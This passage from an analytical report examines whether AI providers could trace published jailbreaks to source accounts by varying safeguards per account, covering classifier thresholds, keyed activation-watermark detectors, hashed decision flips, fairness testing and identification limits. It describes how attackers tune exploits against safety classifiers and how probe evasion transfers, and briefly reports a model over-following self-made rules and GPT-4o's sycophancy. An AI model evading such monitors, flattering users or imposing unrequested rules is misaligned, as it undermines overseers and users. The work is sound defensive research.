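Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests a much larger improvement than a comparison with the 0.073% in their own table. The vulnerability rates are also uncertain. The last one is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 successes on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of one or none.

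A provider that uses safeguard variants to trace jailbreaks can easily set two variants to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic, but showing that they are equally hard to break takes far more work.

### What a threshold reveals about an exploit

An exploit with score *s* gets through on every account whose threshold is above *s*, so the provider learns only that the source account's threshold was above *s*. If the classifier reads only the request, the provider can run the classifier on the exploit once and compare the score with its list of thresholds.

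The provider can narrow down the source further only by assuming that the attacker stopped just under the limit. The natural guess is then the strictest variant that lets the exploit through. For five variants with thresholds of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the table shows the result of that guess when the attacker's final draft scores 0.02 or 0.12 below the limit.

| True threshold | Score, margin 0.02 | Provider's guess | Score, margin 0.12 | Provider's guess |
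|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The guess is always right with the small margin, but with the larger one it is right only for the strictest of the five variants, which is no better than picking at random.

Real margins would vary, because an attacker who sees only whether a draft gets through can't aim for a particular score, and one rewording may move the score a long way. If the final draft is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.10 below the limit, the provider's guess is right about 60% of the time. The guess will be less accurate for attackers who want a dependable exploit, because they will leave larger margins. The model's answers vary between attempts, so an exploit just under the limit will often fail.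 Someone who keeps improving a draft until it works ten times in a row therefore builds in a margin, even without knowing about thresholds.

Varying the thresholds also makes the ranking by success rate unreliable. Apart from chance, the most lenient variant will always rank first or tie for first, whichever variant the attacker used. The provider would have to replace the fixed rates of 80% and 40% with a model of how close attackers come to the threshold, which it has no good way of knowing.

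An exploit developed on an account with a 0.50 threshold gets through on all five variants, so without an assumption about the margin, the scores can identify only the most lenient accounts.

### Unequal protection for users and attackers

To tell thresholds apart despite the attacker's margin, the provider has to space them widely, which gives some users many more false refusals than others. In the bell-curve illustration, suppose the five thresholds refuse 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of harmless requests. A user sending 50 harmless requests a day would meet about 9 false refusals a year on the most lenient variant and 146 on the strictest. Yet all five thresholds lie within 0.9 standard deviations of one another, so an exploit with a margin of one standard deviation would get through on all of them.

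Even among people who share a threshold, false refusals are concentrated on those whose ordinary work resembles the forbidden topics. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with very strict filters, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger the switch, and that an immunologist triggered it with standard cancer terminology. A biologist given a strict tracing variant would have the same trouble through no fault of their own.

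In August, Anthropic reduced the problem by rewriting the biology classifier's rules and updating its training data. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the new classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the first version. A developer using per-account thresholds would have to recalibrate them after every such change, because the same threshold can block different queries on a new classifier.

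Users may also find out. IlSoftware.it reported that some observers of Fable 5 suspected its filters took a user's profile and past conversations into account. Anthropic had in fact planned one hidden measure, which would degrade answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models. After an outcry over the secrecy, it announced within about a day that it would openly switch those users to a weaker model instead. Secretly giving random customers stricter filters could provoke a similar reaction and would be harder to defend, because those customers would have done nothing to prompt it.

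Lenient accounts are easier to misuse. If the provider had used a threshold of 0.60 for everyone, an exploit scoring 0.68 would have worked for nobody. With the five thresholds spread evenly across accounts, it works for a fifth of them, and anyone on those accounts can copy it from a forum. The extra protection on strict accounts does not make up for this, because a determined attacker will look for the weakest variant, for instance by opening several accounts and keeping the one that refuses least. Against such a person, the system is about as strong as its most lenient threshold. A provider could avoid lowering anyone's protection by making its normal threshold the most lenient of the five, but four-fifths of its users would then get more false refusals.

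### Equally strict classifiers with different mistakes

Two classifiers can refuse the same share of harmless requests but block different attacks, so a published jailbreak may get past only the first or only the second, and either result is evidence about which one its source had.

The cheapest version would change how Anthropic's kind of system mixes its two scores. Say that one group of accounts gives the probe a weight of 0.3 and the second classifier 0.7, that another group has the weights the other way round, and that the system blocks any score above 0. These are invented scores for two exploits:

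| Exploit | Probe score | Classifier score | Result with probe at 0.3 | Result with probe at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −3 | −1.5, gets through | 0.5, blocked |
| Second | −3 | 2 | 0.5, blocked | −1.5, gets through |

Varying the weights given to the probe and the classifier works only if the two make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But equal weights were close to the best for stopping attacks, so variants far from that balance would probably be easier to break.

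The two-stage design also causes a difficulty because the probe decides which exchanges go to the second classifier. The second exploit in the table has a low probe score, so it might never reach the second classifier and would then get through on every account. To detect the difference between accounts, the provider would have to send more traffic to the second classifier, which makes up nearly all of the system's cost.

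Varying the probe itself would take very little compute or storage. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Such a probe has about 188,000 weights, so at four bytes each, a million different probes would fit in about 750 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what a million adapters would need.

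Making the probes differ enough is hard. Ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point shared few weak spots, but safety classifiers seem to share more. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, trained a second probe independently of the one they were defending and ran the AutoDAN attack against the second. Of the harmful exchanges this produced, 93% also evaded the first probe. Probes trained for the same purpose apparently learn much the same direction in the model's activations. Attacks tuned against a stand-in for two text-based guard models evaded the real models 79% and 85% of the time.

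If a provider gave each account a newly trained classifier of the same kind, most exploits might therefore work on nearly all of them. The provider could make the probes differ more by letting each use only some of the model's layers. But in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

### Detectors with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues, who first posted their paper in March 2026, wanted detectors that an attacker could not imitate. Their method, activation watermarking, uses a secret key to generate a random vector *w* instead of letting training find the direction. They retrain the language model so that its activations line up with *w* when it writes something harmful and point away from *w* otherwise. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original.

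To check an answer, the detector compares the activation *h* at each token with *w*:

c = (h · w) ÷ (length of h × length of w)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector takes a weighted average of *c* over the answer's tokens and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so an answer that avoids one key's direction is not especially likely to avoid another's.

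The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. For each key, they collected jailbreak prompts that produced harmful answers and escaped that key's detector, then checked the prompts against detectors with other keys. They set each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. On average, 37% of the prompts also escaped another key's detector, with a range of 24% to 59% across pairs of keys.

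This is the closest the literature comes to testing how jailbreaks behave across differently keyed safeguards, and it allows a rough estimate of how well tracing would work. If a provider had ten keys and each of the nine besides the source's independently had a 37% chance of letting an exploit through, the exploit would work on the source's key and, on average, about three others. Replaying the exploit against all ten keys would therefore narrow the suspects to about four on average, and would single out the source only about 1.6% of the time.

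Tracing would work less well for exploits that nobody had tuned against a detector. Ordinary AutoDAN prompts escaped the watermark detector 68% of the time, so with ten keys such an exploit would get past about six of the nine wrong ones. Aremu and colleagues think that some answers trigger the watermark only weakly regardless of the key, and all variants would share this weakness.

The method is a monitor that alerts the provider and shows the user nothing. An attacker therefore can't adapt a draft to their account's key, and the finished exploit can't carry a trace of that key. In the experiments, the attacking program could query a detector for feedback. For real exploits to carry a trace, the provider would have to make the detector block answers, so that attackers could learn from being blocked and adapt. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about how well the method works against people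 who can probe the deployed detector in this way. A detector that blocked answers at a 1% false-alarm rate would also refuse 20 times as much traffic as Anthropic's production system refuses in total, and a less sensitive threshold would let more attacks past every key.

Each key also needs its own retrained model. Retraining took about four hours on one graphics card and lowered scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 points, with the largest drop in programming. Using many variants of a large model raises storage and serving costs, as adapters do.

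The paper's attribution experiment tested whether directions could identify the subject of a leak. The researchers invented 20 people, trained one model to know a secret about each, and gave each person a separate direction. When the model revealed a secret, the strongest direction corresponded to the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Nobody has tested whether keys can identify the account on which an exploit began. The existing method could be adapted to test this by giving an investigator exploits from unknown keys and asking for the key on which each one triggers the weakest response.

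### Changing a tiny share of decisions

A provider could use one classifier for every account and change only a few of its decisions for each. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) does something similar to catch people who copy an image classifier by sending it many pictures and training their own model on its answers. It deliberately mislabels a small fraction of the pictures. A copy trained on those answers learns the mistakes too, so the owner can use them to identify it.

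To choose the pictures, DAWN feeds each one, with a secret key, into a hash function. This produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same picture and key. The system gives a wrong answer if

hash(key, picture) < r × 2¹²⁸

where *r* is the share of answers to change. For six classifiers, Szyller and colleagues calculated that an *r* between 0.03% and 0.43% would be enough to identify a copier among a million customers with near certainty. A copier would send between about 25,000 and 160,000 pictures and collect between 27 and 109 wrong answers. In tests with two copying methods, the copied models reproduced 71 to 100% of the mistakes.

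The hash does not depend on the customer, so everyone who sends the same picture gets the same answer, and customers can't find the altered answers by comparing theirs. The owner identifies a copier by which pictures they sent. To trace jailbreaks, the provider would have to add the account to the hash, so that the same request could get through on one account and fail on another. A customer with two accounts could then find the altered decisions by sending the same requests from both.

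With that change, the provider could give every account its own variant while storing only a key. But it still has to choose which classifier decisions to alter, and the obvious choices work badly.

Suppose the system lets through 0.5% of the requests that the classifier would otherwise block. An exploit that got through only because of this would work on its source account and on about one in 200 others, which would greatly narrow the search for the source. But an attacker would need only about 200 drafts, on average, to get past the classifier, and a program could send those quickly.

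If the system instead blocks, on each account, a different 0.5% of the requests it would otherwise allow, attackers gain nothing. But refusals on a system like Anthropic's would rise from 0.05% to about 0.55% of traffic, and an exploit that works on its source account would still work on 99.5% of the others.

A compromise would change only borderline decisions. The provider could pick a narrow band of scores just under the threshold and use the hash to block half of the requests in it, with a different half for each account. If 0.1% of ordinary requests fall in the band, refusals rise by 0.05 percentage points for every account, which would double Anthropic's refusal rate. An exploit with a score in the band works on about half of all accounts, so the provider can rule out the other half as its source. But an attacker who leaves a large enough safety margin can keep the exploit's score below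 the band, where it works on every account and doesn't help identify the source. The same margin defeats varied thresholds, although this scheme at least treats users equally.

An exploit also provides much less evidence than a copied model. A model owner using DAWN can check dozens of mistakes in one copy, but a jailbreak may be a single message, which can reveal at most one altered decision. A long conversation could reveal more if several of its messages scored in the band.

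Changing even one character gives a new hash, so an attacker whose draft is blocked in the band can add a space and try again until it gets through, and someone who edits the text before posting it destroys the evidence. Szyller and colleagues suggested hashing a simplified version of the classifier's internal activations, which similar pictures share. On handwritten digits, at least 85% of the altered decisions survived small changes to the picture, but the researchers left this step out of their main experiments. *DynaMarks* (2022), a later proposal for marking copied models, also criticises DAWN because someone who sends several nearly identical pictures can spot the one with the odd answer. Rewording changes a request far more than slight noise changes a picture of a digit, and nobody has tested whether the simplified hash would survive rewording.

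## Checking that every variant treats users equally well

A tracing scheme should not give some users worse service, so the provider has to check each variant before releasing it. Here, variation between accounts counts as harmless if any two variants have the same false-refusal rate, answer quality, speed and protection against misuse, within margins set in advance. The margins have to hold for each language and each kind of user as well as on average.

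No two variants are exactly equal, so the test has to allow some difference between them, but even a small difference affects people. If false refusals rise from 0.40% to 0.45% of harmless requests, someone who sends 50 such requests a day gets about 82 false refusals a year instead of 73.

Each of these refusals can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, a weaker model takes over after a flagged request and keeps answering until the user switches back. The safeguards may then flag the conversation again, because the original request is still in it. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifiers stop before the model has written anything. A provider comparing variants should therefore count affected conversations and charges as well as refused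 requests.

### How many requests a test takes

To compare two false-refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester needs this many harmless requests for each setting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the two rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The same formula works for other measures, here with invented rates:

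| Measure | Difference to detect | Test cases per setting |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 0.40% against 0.45% | 265,000 |
| Answer quality (tasks solved) | 60% against 57% | 4,200 |
| Protection (test jailbreaks that work) | 5% against 7% | 2,200 |

Measuring false refusals takes by far the largest sample because they are rare and the allowed difference between variants is small. The programming and jailbreak tests need fewer cases, but each case takes longer, since a programming task may take a model an hour. The jailbreak test also covers only attacks the testers already know. For tracing, different jailbreaks should work on different variants, so the provider can require only that the same total number succeed on each variant. Speed is the easiest to check because the servers can time every request.

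A test that is too small will pass almost any variant. With 10,000 requests per setting, the provider would expect about 40 false refusals on one and 45 on the other, and would detect the difference only about 8% of the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to approve a variant. The provider should calculate the range of differences consistent with the results, and approve the variant only if the whole range lies inside the margin. For two settings with a true rate of 0.40% and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, this takes about 273,000 requests per setting, only slightly more than before.

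Running the same requests under both settings can reduce the number of requests the test needs, because only those that get different results matter. Suppose both settings refuse the same 0.30% of requests, the first alone refuses another 0.10%, and the second alone refuses another 0.15%. About 78,000 requests, each run twice, are then enough. But tracing works best with variants that make different mistakes, and the reduction shrinks as their refusals overlap less.

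Someone also has to check that the refused requests were harmless. With 265,000 requests per setting, that means reading about 2,250 refusals for each comparison.

### Testing a thousand variants

Ten system-prompt sentences, each with two possible wordings, give 1,024 variants, and testing them one by one would take about 272 million requests. Each test also has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so about 51 variants would fail even if all were equally good.

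A factorial design needs far fewer requests. The provider randomly chooses the setting of every component for each test request. Half the requests then have the first wording of sentence one and half have the second. The other nine sentences vary at random in both halves, so their effects average out. The same 530,000 requests can therefore test all ten sentences.

However, each sentence passes or fails on its average effect, and small effects can add up. If each stricter wording adds 0.04 percentage points to the refusal rate, the test may well miss it, because the effect is smaller than the test can reliably detect. With ten such sentences and an average refusal rate of 0.40%, the most lenient combination would refuse 0.20% of harmless requests and the strictest 0.60%, three times as many. Detecting a total difference of 0.05 points between two variants that differ in all ten sentences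 takes about ten times as many requests, or 5 million, even if the effects simply add.

The effects may not simply add, because wordings can interact. Ten components make 45 pairs, and detecting an extra 0.05 points from one particular pair takes about 2.1 million requests. Testing a random sample of complete variants gives only a loose guarantee. If all 20 sampled variants pass, and the test never misses a bad one, the provider can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of all variants, or 143 of 1,024, are bad.

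Monitoring after launch would not close this gap. If the provider spread a million accounts evenly over 1,024 variants, each variant would have about 977 accounts. At 20 requests a day per account, it would collect 265,000 requests in two weeks. But the formula assumes that requests are independent, and one person's requests resemble one another. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

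where *m* is the number of requests per account and ρ measures how alike one account's results are, from 0 to 1. Even if ρ is only 0.01, an endless stream of requests from 977 accounts is worth no more than about 98,000 independent ones, so the test could never reach its intended power. More than 2,650 accounts per variant would be necessary, which limits a million accounts to about 377 variants.

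The practical limit is probably lower, because the provider has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its safeguards. A provider that can run 10 million harmless test requests per release can fully test about 37 variants. To serve more, it has to rely on untested combinations of tested parts. A few dozen thoroughly tested variants seem easier to justify than a thousand of these combinations.

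### Groups that the average hides

Anthropic forecast that filters would interrupt fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions, but that figure meant little for biologists. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It did so openly and for everyone because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Tracing variants could have a similar effect by accident. If biology makes up 2% of harmless requests, and two variants differ only in how often they block those biology requests, an average gap of 0.05 points means a gap of 2.5 points for biologists.

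Twenty languages and five kinds of user make 100 groups, and testing one component separately in each group at the rates above would take 53 million requests. To collect 265,000 requests from a group that sends 1% of the traffic, the provider would have to search through 26.5 million.

Detecting a rise in false refusals takes fewer requests in groups that already have many of them. If 5% of a group's harmless requests are refused, detecting a rise of the same proportion, to 5.6%, takes only about 20,000 requests per setting. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported for the 2026 version of its classifiers, it would take 2.1 million. A provider with a limited budget should therefore start with biology, medicine and security work, where false refusals are most common.

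Each language needs its own tests because a rewording that makes no difference in English may still change how the model treats a request in Finnish. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured how often harmful requests got through in 44 languages, and a false-refusal test would need to cover a similar range of languages with harmless requests. The provider could translate one set of requests into every language so that the results can be compared. It would still need some requests written by native speakers, since people in different countries ask about different things.

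### What happened when users got different versions

AI companies already give users different versions of a product, on purpose or by mistake. Most of the evidence about the effects comes from the companies' own reports of what went wrong. None of these cases involved tracing, but they show how well companies detect unequal treatment.

Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how it fell short of that aim. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. A routine change on August 29 made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least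 one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, no more than 0.18% of requests were misrouted at any point.

Some users fared much worse than these averages suggest because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered someone, it would probably answer their follow-up messages too. Tracing variants also have to be sticky, because a published exploit can identify a user only if that user's safeguards stay the same, so bad luck with a variant would not average out over time.

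Anthropic took weeks to find the cause. Two more bugs appeared in late August, and the mix of complaints and normal experiences looked random. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A provider with hundreds of variants would face the same confusion if one was faulty, although a record of who had which variant would help it sort the complaints.

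A similar problem came up in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, each of which affected different users at different times. One was a system-prompt instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. It now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the Claude Code prompt and checks what each line does.

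That one sentence was meant to change the model's style, unlike a rewording chosen to have no effect. But the case suggests that a quick check is not enough to approve 1,024 prompts, because reliably detecting so small a drop can take thousands of test tasks per setting.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the problem. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for the equal-treatment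 test, especially for protection against misuse, since a user may be happy to get an answer that a safeguard should have stopped.

Safeguards can change how well a model works, even when customers have agreed to them. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly compares two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%. Tracing variants would differ much less than these two, but the gap shows that testers should compare answer quality even when the model's weights are identical.

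### Developers, support staff and outside evaluators

Variants that perform equally well on average can still cause problems for a developer who tests a program on one account and runs it for customers on another. If the accounts have different variants, a request that worked in testing may fail in use, and the developer will look for a fault in the program. The provider can avoid much of this by giving all of an organisation's accounts the same variant. It could also let customers keep their variant for a fixed period when the model changes.

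Users already struggle to find out why a product behaves differently. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, reported that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. Detailed logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that Codex may send requests to GPT-5.2 when automated checks take them for risky security work, sometimes by mistake, which may be what happened. A tracing variant would not appear in those logs, so the user could not have used them to find out that a variant had caused the change.

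Support staff need to see what the customer sees. During the 2026 problems with Claude Code, two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce one of the bugs, and the company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. If accounts have different variants, there is no single public version. Support staff would need a tool that runs a customer's request under that customer's settings without showing the settings, because anyone who can read the whole list of variants can also leak it.

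Published documentation also causes trouble when it matches only some users. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic changed its pricing page for some people to show Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan, and later called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Anthropic had also changed its public documentation. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who called this a mistake that had understandably confused the other 98%. Documentation for a product with variants should describe only what is the same for everyone.

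Outside evaluators have a harder problem, because they usually test through one or a few accounts and publish a conclusion about the model. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new versions after a change to Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody could test hundreds of versions that carefully. If one variant in 20 had a serious weakness, an evaluator with one random variant would have a 5% chance of getting a weak one. Testing ten variants would raise that chance to 40%, and reaching 95% would take 59.

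Academic researchers would also find it hard to repeat one another's work. Two groups that run the same test on different accounts might get different results, and neither could tell whether the cause was chance, a model update or a variant. IlSoftware.it reported a similar complaint from critics of Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work, who said the limits made it impossible to assess the model's real performance objectively.

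It would be better to give all evaluators both a reference variant, which makes their results comparable, and a random sample of the others, because most customers don't have the reference variant. Evaluators would see code names for the variants instead of their settings. People who report jailbreaks need similar care, because staff who try a reported exploit only on their own variant may see it fail and wrongly dismiss the report.

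### Telling users that accounts differ

The closest thing to a trial of secret differences is the hidden limits on Fable 5, which Anthropic dropped after an outcry. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the limits would affect only an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

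In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it had kept the safeguards invisible because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take time to build. It said invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause few false positives. The company nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know which safeguards it has in place and why.

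Suspicion continued after the policy ended. In November 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a company representative had to deny that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage its users' work. He said complaints about unfinished tasks might reflect excessive caution, because the model sometimes follows rules it made for itself too strictly. He also admitted again that the hidden limits had been a mistake. The limits may not have caused the new accusations, but a company that has secretly weakened answers before will have more trouble convincing people when it denies doing so.

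Anthropic meant those limits to make some answers worse, whereas a provider would choose tracing variants that leave ordinary answers as good as before. Users can't see this from outside, so they have only the provider's word that the variants are harmless. That assurance is more credible if the provider gives it before anyone discovers the variants.

The provider can disclose that safeguards vary between accounts without disclosing the settings. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something like this with account-based checks, which they mention without explaining how the account changes the result. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 and 5.5 that it is taking "account trust signals" into account as it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says that its extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests can depend on recent account activity.

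A notice could tell users that safeguards differ slightly in wording and settings between accounts, that this helps the provider find the source of attacks, and how large a difference in false refusals the provider allows. The provider would keep secret which components vary and which account has which variant. The notice would prompt some attackers to compare accounts, but careful ones may do that anyway, and the notice may deter others. A scheme that works only while nobody suspects it would probably not last long on a product with millions of users.

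Publishing the margins would also let an independent auditor check, under a confidentiality agreement, that the variants stay within them for each language and kind of user. The auditor would need the settings and the raw counts for each group, but not the list of which account has which variant.

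## How many variants it takes to identify one account

Even a flawless trace identifies only a variant, so every account that had that variant when the attacker wrote the exploit remains a suspect. The calculations here assume the simplest case, in which the attacker uses a single account.

### Suspects per variant

If a provider spreads N accounts evenly over V variants, a perfect trace leaves N ÷ V suspects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's September 2026 developer conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). Ten system-prompt sentences with two wordings each give 1,024 variants, which would leave about 1.17 million suspects among that many users. With 37 variants, about as many as a provider could fully test with 10 million requests per release, 32 million would remain.

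This narrowing can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of suspects. Singling out one of N accounts takes log₂ N bits, the number of times N can be halved before one remains. For 1.2 billion accounts that is 30.2 bits, and 1,024 variants supply only 10. Each two-way component adds one bit if the provider can read it perfectly, so 31 such components would be enough to give every account a different variant.

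The figure of 1.2 billion comes from OpenAI and counts people active in a given week. The jailbreak could come from a dormant account or from one of several that belong to the same person, but this hardly affects the calculation, because doubling the number of accounts adds only one bit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* puts ChatGPT at 1 billion weekly users in August, and the growth since then has added about a quarter of a bit.

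Restricting the search to paying customers helps only a little. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than 100 million of them in December. If an exploit targets a model that only paying customers can use, the provider needs about 27 bits instead of 30, and 1,024 variants still leave nearly 100,000 suspects.

These figures assume that all variants are equally common. A cautious provider might keep half its users on a standard variant and spread the other half over the remaining 1,023. Half of all exploits would then trace to a group of 600 million users, and the average information from a perfect trace would fall from 10 bits to 6.

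### When the readings are unreliable

An exploit rarely reveals a component's setting with certainty. Suppose the provider works out from its replays which of two equally common settings the source account had, and is right with probability *r*. The most information it can get from one component is

bits per component = 1 − H(r), where H(r) = −r × log₂ r − (1 − r) × log₂(1 − r)

H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the reading. When *r* is 1, no uncertainty remains and the component gives a full bit. When *r* is 0.5, the reading is no better than a coin toss, so H is 1 and the component gives no information. At *r* = 0.8, the provider reads the component correctly four times out of five, but H is 0.722 and the component gives only 0.278 bits. Identifying one of 1.2 billion users takes 30.2 bits, so it requires at least 30.2 / 0.278, or 109, such components.

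| Chance of reading a component correctly | Bits per component | Components needed, at least | Components needed for 95% success, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 57 | 80 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 109 | 160 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 255 | 370 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 1,039 | 1,500 |

The third column gives the minimum for an ideal scheme. In a more practical scheme, the provider assigns settings at random and ranks accounts by how many of their settings match the readings. The last column gives the estimated number of components at which this scheme ranks the source account above all others 95% of the time.

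The same mathematics limits attackers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used it to calculate how many queries someone needs to discover something hidden about a language model, such as its system prompt. If there are K possibilities, each answer leaks I bits, and the attacker accepts an error rate of ε, the number of queries is at least

((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) ÷ I

For tracing, K is the number of accounts and I is the information from one component. With 1.2 billion accounts, a 5% error rate and *r* = 0.8, the formula gives 100 components. This is slightly fewer than 109 because the formula allows some mistakes.

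Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the theory with experiments on seven models. The number of queries adaptive attacks needed was inversely proportional to the information each answer leaked, so doubling the information roughly halved the queries. Attacks that did not adapt to the answers needed far more queries than the minimum. A provider resembles these attackers in that it must choose its components before it sees the exploit.

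All these figures also assume the errors are independent. If one quirk of an exploit's wording causes the provider to misread five components at once, those five readings give little more information than one. More replays can raise *r* only to a limit, because they don't correct an accidental fit.

### What a provider could realistically read

A hundred components is far more than the methods in the earlier sections provide. A generous count might include ten reworded sentences in the system prompt, eight opening phrases for refusals (equivalent to three two-way components), a choice of two classifier thresholds, a choice of two ways to weight a probe against a classifier, and four adapters (equivalent to two components), for a total of 17. If the provider read all 17 perfectly, about 9,000 of the 1.2 billion users would remain as candidates. With 80% accuracy, the 17 components give at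 most 4.7 bits, equivalent to narrowing 1.2 billion users to 45 million. With 60% accuracy, they give half a bit and leave about 850 million.

Those accuracies are guesses, because nobody has measured how well a jailbreak reveals a component's setting. The closest measurement comes from Aremu and colleagues' activation-watermarking experiment, in which 37% of the prompts that escaped one key also escaped a second. If each wrong key independently let through 37% of exploits, replaying an exploit on ten keys would give about 1.3 bits of information on average about which key it came from, compared with 3.3 bits if the replay always identified the key.

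System prompts may yield even less information. In Park and colleagues' test, only 20.4% of the attack strings changed when the system prompt did. If each of those revealed which prompt had produced it, and the provider guessed between the two prompts for the rest, it would be right about 60% of the time, as in the worst row of the table. Small rewordings would probably leave even more of the strings unchanged.

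When an exploit reveals nothing about a component, the provider would do better to leave that component out of the calculation than to guess. The 20.4% of clear readings then provide 0.204 bits per component, about seven times as much as when they are mixed with guesses, and the minimum for 1.2 billion users falls from about 1,000 components to 148. This works only if the provider can recognise the uninformative cases, which is difficult because replays tend to point to the more permissive prompt, whichever prompt the exploit came from.

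### Why an accurate trace can still accuse the wrong person

Most users with the variant an exploit is traced to are innocent. Suppose the provider traces an exploit to one variant out of 1,024 and finds that a particular user had it. About 1.17 million other users had it too, so with nothing else to go on, the chance that this user's account is the source is less than one in a million. This differs from the chance that an innocent user would have that variant, which is 1 in 1,024.

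The same arithmetic applies when every account has its own variant but the tracing sometimes makes mistakes. At 97% accuracy, which is within the range that Fang and colleagues reported for five image classifiers, each of the four innocent copies is wrongly identified as the source in 0.75% of cases if the errors fall evenly on them. At that rate, an average of 7,500 innocent accounts in a million would fit the exploit better than the source does.

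The average may be misleading. The errors might all come from 3% of exploits that each match thousands of innocent accounts. The provider would then still find the right account for the other 97%. A test with five copies can't show whether this is the case. It shows that one attack gives at least 2.1 bits of information, while picking one account out of a million takes about 20 bits.

Bayes' rule shows how rare false matches must be. Suppose each of a million accounts is equally likely to be the source, and a test flags the true source 97% of the time and an innocent account with probability *f*. The chance that a flagged account is the source is then

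0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 1,000,000 × f)

*f* has to be about one in 100 million for that chance to reach 99%. The provider would struggle to demonstrate such a low rate. Even if it tested exploits of known origin and found no false matches, it would need about 300 million comparisons to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100 million. It could collect them by replaying 300 exploits on a million variants each, but those comparisons would not be independent, because one exploit that works everywhere would produce a million false matches.

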